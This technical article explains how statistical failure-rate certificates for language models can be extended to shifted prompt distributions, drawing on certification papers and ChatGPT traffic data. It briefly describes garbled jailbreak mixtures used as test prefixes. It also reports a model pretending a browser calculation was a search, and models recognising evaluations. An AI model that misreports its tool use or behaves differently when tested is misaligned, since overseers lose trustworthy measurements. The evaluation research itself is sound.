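# Making behavioural guarantees for language models hold when the prompts change

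## What does a guarantee over a prompt distribution promise?

A large language model responds to a text, the prompt, by drawing one word fragment (a token) at a time from a probability distribution. Before release, developers run the model on a collection of prompts and count how often it misbehaves, for example by leaking private data or writing insecure code. A certificate uses fairly simple statistics to turn that count into a bound on the model's failure rate, which holds with stated confidence under stated assumptions. The most important assumption here is about where the prompts come from. An ordinary certificate covers one prompt distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different prompts reach the model, but users of the deployed model send prompts from another. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the study of decisions and bounds that hold for the worst distribution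 in a chosen set, offers a way to extend the certificate.

Write P for the tested prompt distribution and Q for the one met in deployment. Someone draws a prompt x from P, the model responds, and a judge (a classifier, a string match, another language model or a person) gives the response a loss between 0 and 1. In the simplest case the loss is 1 if the response breaks the specified behaviour and 0 if it does not. The average loss is then the failure rate: the probability that a response to a randomly drawn prompt breaks the specified behaviour. Chance enters twice, in the choice of prompt and in the choice of response. If f(x) is the probability that the model fails on prompt x, the failure rate under P is

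R(P) = Σ P(x) · f(x),

with the sum running over all prompts. A failure rate of 0.1% can therefore mean that the model fails once in a thousand tries on every prompt, or that it always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others. A certificate for P treats the two models alike. A change in the prompts does not.

### From a sample of prompts to a bound

To make a certificate, a tester first fixes P, either by writing a procedure that generates prompts or by choosing a log of past traffic to draw from. The tester then draws n prompts that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that every draw comes from the same P and no draw influences another. The model answers each prompt, and the judge counts k failures. The tester then calculates an upper bound on the failure rate, using a formula that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. At 95% confidence, the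 bound is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures in n draws is exactly 5%. At any higher failure rate, k or fewer failures would be even less likely.

Suppose 3,000 independently drawn prompts produce no failure. A model with failure rate p would achieve this with probability (1 − p)^3000. Setting this probability equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%. For n prompts with no failures, the bound is approximately 3/n. One failure in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and three would raise it to 0.26%. The 95% refers to the procedure, which, when repeated on fresh samples, gives a bound below the true failure rate at most one time in twenty.

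Whether a 0.1% failure rate is small depends on traffic. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends judging operational risk by the expected number of failures, which is the number of queries times the failure rate. At ten million queries a day, a 0.1% rate means ten thousand expected failures a day.

A sample with no failures also leaves the failure rate uncertain. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare secret tokens without leaking timing information. Two thousand sampled responses typically contained no failure, either before or after the training, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. Answering that by direct counting took a few hundred thousand responses. They also cite an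 evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. If those runs were independent draws, they exclude only rates above about 0.11%, which is close to the running example. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a sample contains no harmful response, the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is zero, so the data also cannot show that the model ever fails.

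Several common shortcuts make the bound invalid even if the prompt distribution doesn't shift. If the 3,000 prompts are really 300 conversations of ten turns each, and a conversation tends to go wrong as a whole or not at all, the tester has closer to 300 observations, and the bound is about 1%. A developer who tries ten system prompts on the same 3,000 prompts and keeps one with no failures has had ten chances to get a clean result by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the standard remedy, a union bound, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, each bound must hold at 99.5% confidence, and 3,000 prompts with no failures then give a bound of 0.18%. Clopper-Pearson handles only yes-or-no outcomes, so graded losses, such as a harm score of 0.3, need a different formula. Hoeffding's inequality,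 the usual textbook choice, gives a bound of 2.2% for 3,000 prompts with an average loss of zero.

### What current certifiers cover

The most direct application to language models is LLMCert-B, from *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It addresses counterfactual bias, meaning responses that differ in substance when two prompts differ only in the demographic group they mention. One draw from P is a set of such prompts, each with the same random prefix. The prefix may be a string of random tokens or a jailbreak, a text written to get around a model's safety training. The program interleaves the jailbreak's instructions with lines from other jailbreaks and garbles them in places. For open models, another variant adds noise to the jailbreak's embedding, the numerical vectors that represent its text. For each of 250 test items about professions, the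 team drew 50 prefixes and computed a two-sided 95% interval for the probability of an unbiased set of responses.

GPT-4 gave unbiased responses 99.8% of the time without a prefix and 99.9% of the time with the main jailbreak in its original wording. Over the distribution of jailbreak mixtures, its average interval was 80% to 96%. Mistral-7B gave unbiased responses 100% of the time without a prefix, but its average interval over the mixtures was 22% to 42%. The benchmark scores were accurate for the prompts in the benchmark but predicted behaviour on the mixtures poorly.

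With only fifty draws, even fifty unbiased outcomes give a lower end of 0.93. The many intervals of roughly 0.93 to 1.0 in the results are therefore the best possible on this test, and they still allow a failure rate of 7%. The loss also comes from an automatic bias detector that agreed with human judgement in 76% of cases, so the certificate bounds how often the detector flags bias, not how often a person would.

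The distributions in LLMCert-B are short random programs, and the same research group later built Lumos, a language for writing them (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025). A user lays out possible scenarios as a graph whose nodes might be questions, medical facts or objects on a road. The program draws random pieces of the graph, templates and outside tools turn them into prompts, and a built-in routine passes the outcomes to Clopper-Pearson or another method. For the samples to be i.i.d., the tools must carry no memory from one run to the next, so a judge model must start a fresh session every time. Their behaviour on a given input must also stay the same during the test. If a provider updated its judge model halfway through, the test would no longer meet this requirement, and no one would notice.

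Their driving example shows how narrow a valid certificate can be. Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, answered whether a right turn was possible in simulated road scenes. The road was always clear, so the correct answer was always yes. From 200 sampled scenes per condition, the 95% interval for the probability of a correct answer was 0.78 to 0.88 at noon in clear weather and 0.03 to 0.10 in hard rain. The clear-weather certificate is sound, but it is no help to someone driving in the rain. Another model, Llava, did better in rain on a question about braking, scoring between 0.19 and 0.30 in clear weather and between 0.58 and 0.71 in rain. A tester could not have predicted whether rain would raise or lower the score.

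Both of these certifiers usually take one response per prompt, which mixes the two sources of chance. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) separates them. For a single prompt, the algorithm grows a tree of possible responses, always expanding the most probable unresolved branch. It adds up the probability of the finished responses that satisfy the specification and of those that violate it. The probability left in unresolved branches is the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the chance of an acceptable response. This stage involves no sampling, so the bounds for each prompt are certain. The team calls a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response is provably below 90%. They then sample 300 prompts, each a request wrapped in an adversarial system prompt, and apply Clopper-Pearson to the number of risky ones.

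In the privacy task, a prompt counts as risky if the model produces an address from a leaked set of Enron emails with a probability above 10%. At least 42% of the prompt distribution was risky for each of five open-weight models, at 95% confidence. In the toxicity task, the certified minimum was 14% for Qwen3-4B and between 83% and 90% for three other models. These figures are lower bounds on risk, so they can show that a model is risky but not that it is safe. Prompts whose bounds straddle the threshold count as not risky, so the remaining 58% in the privacy task can't be assumed safe. The method also needs access to the model's next-token probabilities, and the tests capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens. Unlike a failure rate averaged over all prompts, the method can show whether failures cluster on particular prompts, which matters when the prompt distribution shifts.

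### The fine print

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) states the conditions of a certificate more fully than most papers do. It certifies safety judges, models that read a prompt and a response and decide whether the response is safe. It bounds the judge's risk, the probability that its verdict is wrong. Because the judge reads responses as well as prompts, the distribution of its inputs depends on the generator, the model that writes the responses.

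Clopper-Pearson needs test data that played no part in training. Their technique instead uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which lets the same labelled examples serve for both training and certification. The bound rises with the judge's error on those examples and with the number of bits needed to describe what the judge has learned, divided by the number of examples. A judge whose training fits in a few bits cannot have memorised the sample, so Lamb and colleagues freeze an existing guardrail model, train a tiny addition to it, and compress the addition, in one configuration to 80 bits. On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 labelled prompt-response pairs, this gives upper bounds on the error rate between 0.169 and 0.226. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method whose additions take 0.8 to 28 million bits there, gives a bound of 1.000, which is vacuous because it excludes no error rate.

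The conditions follow from the definition of the certified distribution. Four things must stay the same between certification and deployment: the generator's weights, its decoding procedure (the rule that turns next-token probabilities into text), its system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's words) and the distribution of prompts. If any of them changes, the developer must compute the guarantee again. Lamb and colleagues point out that, for a judge already trained, this takes only one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. Collecting and labelling that sample is harder, and a developer does not yet have one on the day the traffic changes. The conditions place no limit on how hostile the prompts may be. P can consist entirely of jailbreak attempts, as it does in one of their four benchmarks, provided that deployment brings the same attempts in the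 same proportions.

The Lumos experiments suggest that changing the decoding procedure can substantially change a guarantee, even when the weights and the kind of prompt stay the same. Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model would keep email addresses private under adversarial prefixes. With one response per prompt under the model's default decoding, the interval for the probability of a private response was 0.94 to 0.99. When they ran BEAVER over the model's whole distribution of responses, the interval averaged 0.52 to 0.76.

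### Three ways deployment can break the promise

Let g(x) be the probability that the deployed system fails on prompt x. Users experience a failure rate of R(Q) = Σ Q(x) · g(x), while the certificate bounds Σ P(x) · f(x). These two sums can differ because the weights on the prompts change, because g(x) differs from f(x) on the same prompt, or because Q includes prompts that P does not.

Covariate shift means that the distribution of prompts changes while the model's behaviour on each prompt stays the same. The driving model fails on very roughly 17% of scenes in clear weather and 94% in rain. If 5% of the test scenes are rainy, its overall failure rate is about 21%. If half of the scenes in deployment are rainy, the rate rises to about 55%, even though the model is unchanged and every deployment scene could have appeared in the test.

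In the running example, suppose the model always fails on a group of prompts that makes up one thousandth of P, and never fails elsewhere. A sample of 3,000 prompts would include none from that group about 5% of the time, so the group's existence is just consistent with the clean result and the 0.1% bound. If the group is twenty times more common under Q, the failure rate rises to 2%. The group's density ratio, the number of times more likely a prompt is under Q than under P, is then 20. If the same failures were spread evenly over all prompts, the change of mix would not affect the failure rate. An ambiguity set, the set of distributions for which a robust guarantee must hold, deals with covariate shift by limiting how far such reweighting may go.

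Conditional shift is a change in how often the same recorded prompt leads to failure. It can happen when the provider replaces the model's weights, a search tool starts to return different documents, or a correct answer goes out of date. Reweighting the old test results cannot correct for this, because they don't include the new failures. Whether a change counts as conditional shift depends on what the test log records. If the log holds only the user's last message, a new system prompt or a longer conversation history appears as conditional shift, because the same message now has a different failure probability. If the log holds every token that reaches the model, the same event is a change in the prompts. That change may be covariate shift, which is easier to bound, or it may produce prompts that P never contained.

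Those new prompts are the worst case for a certificate. Where P(x) is zero, the density ratio is not finite and the sample gives no information about f(x) without a further assumption that links new prompts to old ones. Suppose 5% of deployed traffic is new in this sense and the rest follows P exactly. The best available upper bound is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%, and testing three million prompts from P instead of three thousand would barely lower it. Template-based distributions are especially prone to this problem because they give zero probability to any prompt the template cannot produce. LLMCert-B's mixtures always include the main jailbreak in the prefix, so an ordinary user's everyday question lies outside the certified distribution. A P defined as "the traffic this product received last spring" covers a wider range of prompts, but nobody can list which ones it includes.

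Real changes tend to mix these cases, and guarantees tuned on one dataset have done badly on the next. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested confidence thresholds chosen on ARC, a set of school science questions, to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 20%. When the same thresholds were used on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the error rate exceeded that limit by about 30 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by little more than one point for Qwen2.5-14B. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports a more complete failure. Its method outputs a set of labels for a record of network traffic, calibrated so that the set contains the true label 90% of the time. On records from a different dataset, the set contained the true label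 in none of 2,000 cases, in all 12 combinations tested. Two of the models still named the right label as their top guess 77% to 78% of the time, so someone monitoring only accuracy could have missed the loss of the guarantee.

How far prompts drift in practice has to be measured, and some shifts are hard to see from the prompts. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) studies when a model should decline to decide. Even the best rules in that study exceeded a 10% risk budget in two or three of 27 tests under shift. When only the proportions of the correct answers changed, every detector that relied on embeddings or on the model's confidence missed the change. A simple statistical test on the model's decisions caught it in 95% to 99% of the affected streams.

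## How far do real prompts drift from the ones a model was tested on?

Every month OpenAI has a language model sort a million consumer ChatGPT messages by topic, which gives a public record of how the prompts to one product have drifted. The latest release, which accompanied OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), runs from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 files and found that help with programming, mathematics and data analysis also fell, from 13.5% of messages to 4.6%. Requests for images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%, and the share of messages about work dropped from 51.6% to 32.2%.

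A topic's new share divided by its old share is the average density ratio of its prompts. For media requests this is 4.4, so some of those prompts became at least 4.4 times as likely. For technical help it is about 0.34. Suppose the 3,000 clean prompts in the running example came from July 2024, and the mix of prompts within each topic stayed the same. By September 2026, the 0.1% bound would have risen to 0.44% if every failure were a media request, or fallen to 0.034% if every failure were a request for technical help. Topic shares don't capture changes within a topic, so the density ratios of individual prompts must vary at least this widely, and probably much more.

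The people sending the prompts changed too. Rijo reports that users aged 65 and over tripled their share of messages, from 0.9% to 2.7%, and that users with typically feminine first names went from 42.2% to 51.8%. Individual users also broadened their range of topics. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) follows people who donated their chat histories to researchers, and finds that the diversity of each person's topics, on the Shannon index, rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If the index uses natural logarithms, that is like going from 2.7 equally common topics to 5.5.

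Some drift is predictable from the time of year and the time of day. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of Americans shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Questions about schoolwork climb in late August, fall by half over the winter break and fade again in summer. Health is the main subject of about one conversation in ten overall, but of one in eight at five or six in the morning. A tester who draws all the prompts in July, or during office hours, will therefore get a different mix of topics from the one the model receives over a full year.

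Drift in one product doesn't reliably predict drift in another. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares Bing Copilot with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. In Copilot, the number of messages per conversation and their complexity both rose about 1.5-fold over the study period. In WildChat, conversations and sentences became slightly shorter. Information gathering fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of WildChat use but rose in ChatGPT.

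How much information seeking rose in ChatGPT depends on the sample. In earlier figures, summarised in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, it grew from 14% to 24% of messages by June 2025. In the newer data it is about one message in five, and Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes that the increase is smaller than before. OpenAI's sample also leaves out business accounts, people who opted out of training, and Codex, its coding agent, so part of the fall in technical help may be programmers moving to Codex. For someone certifying ChatGPT, the fall is still a real shift, but it doesn't show that people want less help with code.

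### Models trained on older prompts

What people ask a model can change without affecting how well it responds. Seegmiller and Preum (2026, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*) studied the connection using a framework called LENS. They took the opening prompts of 479,000 English conversations in WildChat and sorted them by date, user group and place. They divided the dates into twelve equal batches, which they call months. They grouped users by how early they started using the service and how many prompts they send per day, counting each internet address as one person. The nine places include Tokyo, Paris and California.

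Seegmiller and Preum compared models in 192 settings, each of which pairs older or foreign prompts with the prompts a model would receive after release, such as prompts from Tokyo with prompts from California. In each setting, they compared a model fine-tuned on the first set with a reference model fine-tuned on the second, using WildChat's recorded responses as the target. Both models answered 100 other prompts from the second set, and GPT-4o picked the better response. They trained 81 models in total by fine-tuning three base models (Llama3-8B and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5) on each of 27 sets of prompts.

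The MAUVE score measures this drift by comparing the embeddings of two collections of texts. It is near 1 when the collections are alike, and two random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96.

| Shift | Settings | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Another user group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Another place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

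On average, a model lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons to one trained on the new prompts. This is not a failure rate, because a response can lose a comparison and still be acceptable. The comparisons are also between two models on the same prompts, whereas a certificate is about one model on two sets of prompts. LENS therefore shows that training data from the right users is valuable, but not how much a tested model's failure rate would change.

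Within each kind of shift, more drift tended to go with more losses. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons on month 7, above the 44% average for time. Tokyo and California had unusually similar prompts for two places, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and their loss rate was 77%, below the 88% average for places. The pattern did not hold across kinds of shift. The time settings also averaged a MAUVE of 0.54, but their loss rate was much lower than that of Tokyo and California. User groups drifted least by this measure, yet models trained on another user group lost almost as often as those trained on another place.

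The design probably explains much of this. In the time settings, the reference model trained on every month up to and including the new one, so its training data included the early months the other model trained on. For example, a model trained on months 0 to 2 might be compared with one trained on months 0 to 5. For user groups and places, the two training sets came from different people or different regions.

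A few heavy users may also account for part of the drift between places. Both of the published examples from Pennsylvania ask for a script about college sports and appear to come from one person. One of the Paris examples is in French, although the study was supposed to include only English prompts. The models are also small, and each learned to follow instructions largely from 5,000 to 10,000 prompts. A commercial model is trained on a far wider range of requests, and there is no reason to expect it to be as sensitive to drift.

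### Forecasting failure rates from old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to what a certificate needs, because it measures how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real use. The researchers take conversations with a model already in service, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased next model write the response. A grader model checks that response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the forecast rates of misbehaviour with the observed ones.

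The data cover about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They exclude business accounts, API use, conversations with attachments and people who don't let OpenAI use their data. Under GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in fewer than 0.1% of responses. The running example's clean sample of 3,000 prompts rules out only rates above 0.1%, so it could not have distinguished any of those 15 rates from zero.

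The simplest test was whether the simulation could predict which problems would get worse. The team compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" evaluations, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the comparable cases in which the true rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they produced no unsafe responses from any model and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16. Nine of the 13 cases come from releases that the team analysed in retrospect, and only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were fixed before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

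For GPT-5.4, the team had also preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict failure rates better than assuming that GPT-5.4 misbehaves exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. The hypothesis failed because the simulation, though closer in 11 of 20 categories, was no better on average (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. So in nearly half the categories, a new model and a few months of new prompts together changed the failure rate by less than a factor of 1.5.

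Some forecasts were badly off, and the worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If changing prompts had caused this error, we would have little hope of certifying a model's behaviour in advance.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and again on conversations from its own. The model and the test environment were the same both times, so any difference comes from the prompts. They then measured the effect of the environment by comparing the simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations with the real responses. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including calculator hacking. The simulation had used different sampling software from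 the live product, which the team has since fixed, and it could not always reproduce what the model's tools would have returned. With prompt drift alone, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

This is close to a direct measurement of covariate shift on a deployed model. The prompts from GPT-5.2's deployment date from December 2025 and January 2026, and those from GPT-5.4's date from 12 to 26 March 2026. A 2.5-fold increase would raise a failure rate from 0.1% to 0.25%. But 2.5 is only the largest factor among 20 categories across one pair of periods, and the next pair could exceed it. Sampling noise also affects it. The forecast for extremism, 1.3 cases per 100,000, is based on two or three cases, because the sample from GPT-5.2's deployment held about 200,000 conversations.

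Prompts also drift between releases. In the earlier deployments the team tracked misbehaviour week by week, and the rate for the typical category varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may have come from changes to the system prompt during those weeks rather than from users. Still, it suggests drawing P from recent traffic, and the team concluded that its long sampling window may have been a mistake.

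Apart from any change over time, test prompts can differ from real traffic because they look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each was an evaluation or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from real traffic. Ignoring sampling error, this means that the distribution of transcripts from any of these tests can share at most about 6.5% of its probability with that of real traffic. The model's reasoning also raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 1.2% to 26.8% of responses in alignment tests and 0.018% of responses in real traffic. For the simulated deployments, all of these rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic.

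### The same questions in a new template

The smallest edit in these studies had one of the largest effects. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested Qwen3-4B on ARC's multiple-choice science questions and had it answer only when an uncertainty score was below a threshold. They used the Clopper-Pearson bound to set the threshold on a separate set of questions, so that at most 10% of the answers given should be wrong. With the standard prompt template, the model answered 86.9% of the questions and got 7.3% of those answers wrong.

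The next test kept the questions and the threshold but changed the template. Formal academic phrasing made hardly any difference. The model answered 90.0% of the questions, and 7.8% of its answers were wrong. A template that asked for explicit reasoning steps broke the guarantee. The model answered 67.4% of the questions, and 20.3% of its answers were wrong, twice the permitted rate.

Salem and colleagues attribute this to the model spreading its probability over several reasoning steps before it answers, which raises the uncertainty score. That explains why the model answered less often but does not by itself explain the extra errors, since a uniformly higher score would only make a fixed threshold stricter. Under the new template, a score below the threshold must also have become weaker evidence of a correct answer.

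Choosing a new threshold with questions in the reasoning template reduced the error rate on answered questions to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36.0% of the questions. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 13.7% to 2.4%, and right answers fell from 53.7% to 33.6%. The repair needed no retraining, only a few hundred labelled examples in the new template. But a developer has to know that the template has changed, and an operator who rewrites a system prompt may not realise that doing so voids the guarantee.

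In another experiment, Salem and colleagues kept the template the same and changed only the mix of questions. They set the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard, a density ratio of just 1.5 for the hard questions. For Qwen3-4B, the average error rate among answered questions rose from 7.0% to 9.9%. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% without the shift, which was already above the 5% that the method aims for. The team had sorted the questions by the model's own uncertainty score, which could have biased the result. When they used another model's score instead, the error rate still exceeded the limit in 31% of trials.

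A shift in prompts can also make a threshold too cautious. With a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 28.8% of ARC, compared with 69.5% when the threshold was set on ARC itself. With thresholds set on MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B and another small model, Gemma-3-4B, answered none of the ARC questions.

### Why large drift can have small effects

These results look contradictory. Prompts from two places can be almost unrecognisable to each other by MAUVE, while months of drift in ChatGPT's traffic changed no category's failure rate by more than about 2.5-fold, and a slight change in the share of hard questions was enough to break a guarantee. The arithmetic of reweighting explains most of it. Write w(x) for the density ratio Q(x)/P(x), and suppose that Q contains only prompts that P could have produced and that the model itself has not changed. Then

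R(Q) = Σ P(x) · w(x) · f(x) = R(P) + Cov(w, f),

where the covariance is taken over prompts drawn from P. The second step holds because the average of w under P is always 1. Drift therefore changes the failure rate only to the extent that prompts which became more common fail more often, or less often, than the rest. If ChatGPT's users switch from cover letters to recipes and the model misbehaves equally rarely on both, w can range widely and the failure rate will not move. In the experiment with hard questions, w never exceeded 1.5, but the extra weight went straight to the questions the model got wrong.

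Measures like MAUVE compare texts and contain no information about f. They can show that w is far from 1 for many prompts, which is a reason to re-examine a certificate, but they can't show whether the failure rate has risen. The failure rate can stay the same despite a low MAUVE score, and it can rise seriously despite a high one if the few prompts that became more common are the dangerous ones.

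WildChat allows an unusually direct comparison because Williams and colleagues used it too. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 respond to 100,000 of its conversations and treated the results as forecasts for ChatGPT. The prompts were about two years old or more and came from people who had signed up for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they should be far from 2026 traffic by any text measure. The forecasts were off from the true misbehaviour rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time. This loss of accuracy is real but small next to the 87% and 88% loss rates that LENS found within WildChat itself. However, the two studies measured different things on very different models, and the misbehaviour rates are the relevant measure for a certificate.

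Averages over all traffic can still hide differences between kinds of request. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied what happens when a developer picks the model that tested safest and it then receives other kinds of harmful request. They used HELM Safety, a benchmark with published results for 44 models on 393 requests in seven categories of harm. When they split the requests at random and picked the model that looked safest on one part, its rate of harmful responses on the other part was close to that of the best available model. The gap was 0.3 percentage points with two models to choose from and 3 points with all 44. When the new requests came from categories the developer had not tested, the gap grew to 4.5 and 11.3 points. The random split already accounts for bad luck in choosing a model, so most of the increase comes from different models being weak in different categories.

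The formula doesn't help with prompts that P could never have produced. Every question in Salem and colleagues' reasoning and formal templates was new in this sense. Both templates have an infinite density ratio, yet one led to twice the permitted error rate and the other did no harm. OpenAI's comparisons mostly avoid the problem because they involve neighbouring releases of a single chat product. Williams and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. For example, when a chatbot gains access to its users' email, the old log contains no conversations in which it could have sent the wrong message.

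## How does an ambiguity set extend a certificate to shifted prompts?

An ordinary certificate bounds one number, the failure rate R(P). To cover shifted prompts, the tester chooses an ambiguity set U, a collection of distributions around P, and bounds the highest failure rate that any of them can produce. This is the worst-case risk:

R*(U) = sup R(Q), over all Q in U,

where "sup" (supremum) means the smallest number that no R(Q) exceeds. If the deployment distribution belongs to U, its failure rate is at most R*(U), and the tester does not need to know which member of U it is.

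In their survey of the field, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Most research in the field looks for the decision with the best worst case. Certifying a model is simpler because the model is already fixed, so the only task is to find the worst distribution for it.

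If Q contains only prompts that P could have produced, choosing Q means choosing a weight for every prompt, its density ratio w(x). Suppose a hypothetical adversary chooses these weights, making some of the tested prompts more common and others rarer. The weights cannot be negative and must average 1 under P, so more weight on one prompt means less on others. The ambiguity set limits which weights the adversary can choose. Without that limit, the adversary would put all the weight on the prompts where the model fails most often.

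### Four ways to limit the reweighting

A common choice is an f-divergence, which charges a penalty φ(w) for each density ratio and averages the penalties over P:

D(Q, P) = Σ P(x) · φ(w(x)).

The function φ is convex and equals zero at w = 1, so a prompt whose weight is unchanged adds nothing to the divergence. The ambiguity set contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most the radius r. Four choices of φ cover most uses.

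| Divergence | Penalty φ(w) | May Q include prompts that P never produces? |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ · abs(w − 1) | Yes |
| Squared Hellinger distance | ½ · (√w − 1)² | Yes |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | w ln w − w + 1 | No |
| Chi-square | (w − 1)² | No |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. The Hellinger distance, written ρ below, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no prompt in common. KL is the average log density ratio, ln w, over prompts drawn from Q, measured in nats. Chi-square is the variance of w over prompts drawn from P.

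The last column follows from how each penalty grows. KL and chi-square penalties grow faster than w, so the divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to a prompt that P never produces. If P is built from a template, the distributions in a KL or chi-square set therefore contain only prompts that the template can generate. The other two penalties grow no faster than w, so their sets allow some probability on new prompts, and in the worst case the model fails on all of them.

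An f-divergence also does not account for what prompts mean. It treats a light paraphrase of a tested prompt and a request in another language as equally new, whereas transport distances measure how far apart the texts are.

### The worst case for a pass/fail test

Suppose that failures make up a share p of the tested cases, and the adversary wants to raise it to q. Because φ is convex, the cheapest way is to multiply the weight of every failing case by the same factor, q/p, and that of every passing case by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The adversary can therefore reach q only if

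p · φ(q/p) + (1 − p) · φ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ r,

and the worst-case failure rate is the largest q that satisfies this.

For total variation, each of the two terms equals (q − p)/2, so

q = p + r.

For chi-square, the left side simplifies to (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), which gives

q = p + √(r · p(1 − p)).

For KL, q solves the equation kl(q, p) = r, where

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

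This has no simple closed-form solution, but a computer can find q by bisection. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) uses the same two-outcome reduction of KL to show that if some of the text in a reference collection is invalid, a model within a finite KL divergence of that collection must sometimes produce invalid text too.

For the Hellinger distance, the condition becomes √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ≥ 1 − ρ². If p = sin²α and q = sin²β, the left side is the cosine of β − α. The distance therefore limits an angle, and the worst case is

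q = sin²(arcsin √p + arccos(1 − ρ²)).

All four results stop at 100%.

A "case" in this derivation is a prompt together with the response the model gave. Covariate shift can make a prompt more common, but it scales the good and bad responses to that prompt by the same factor. The formulas are therefore exact if failures are concentrated on prompts where the model always fails, and too cautious if they are spread more evenly. We cannot tell which is true from a log with one response per prompt, so the certificate has to be based on the assumption that failures are concentrated.

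The true failure rate p under P is also unknown, and the tester has only an upper confidence bound on it. That bound is enough because the worst case never falls as p rises. If p is at most 0.1%, the worst case is at most the formula's value at 0.1%. Clopper-Pearson gives 95% confidence that p is at most 0.1%, so the bound on the worst case holds with at least the same confidence. The guarantees for every distribution in the set follow from this one bound on p, so the tester does not have to split the permitted error probability among them, as with a union bound. For the same reason, the tester can calculate bounds for fifty different radii from one sample. A sample from P cannot check whether deployment stays within any of these radii, so that remains a separate assumption.

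The table gives the results for the running example, and for a sample ten times as large that also contains no failures.

| Ambiguity set | Worst case after 3,000 clean prompts (p = 0.1%) | Worst case after 30,000 clean prompts (p = 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 0.1 | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Chi-square, 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.33% |
| KL, 0.1 nats | 3.75% | 2.3% |
| KL, 1 nat | 22% | 16% |
| Hellinger distance, 0.1 | 3.0% | 2.3% |

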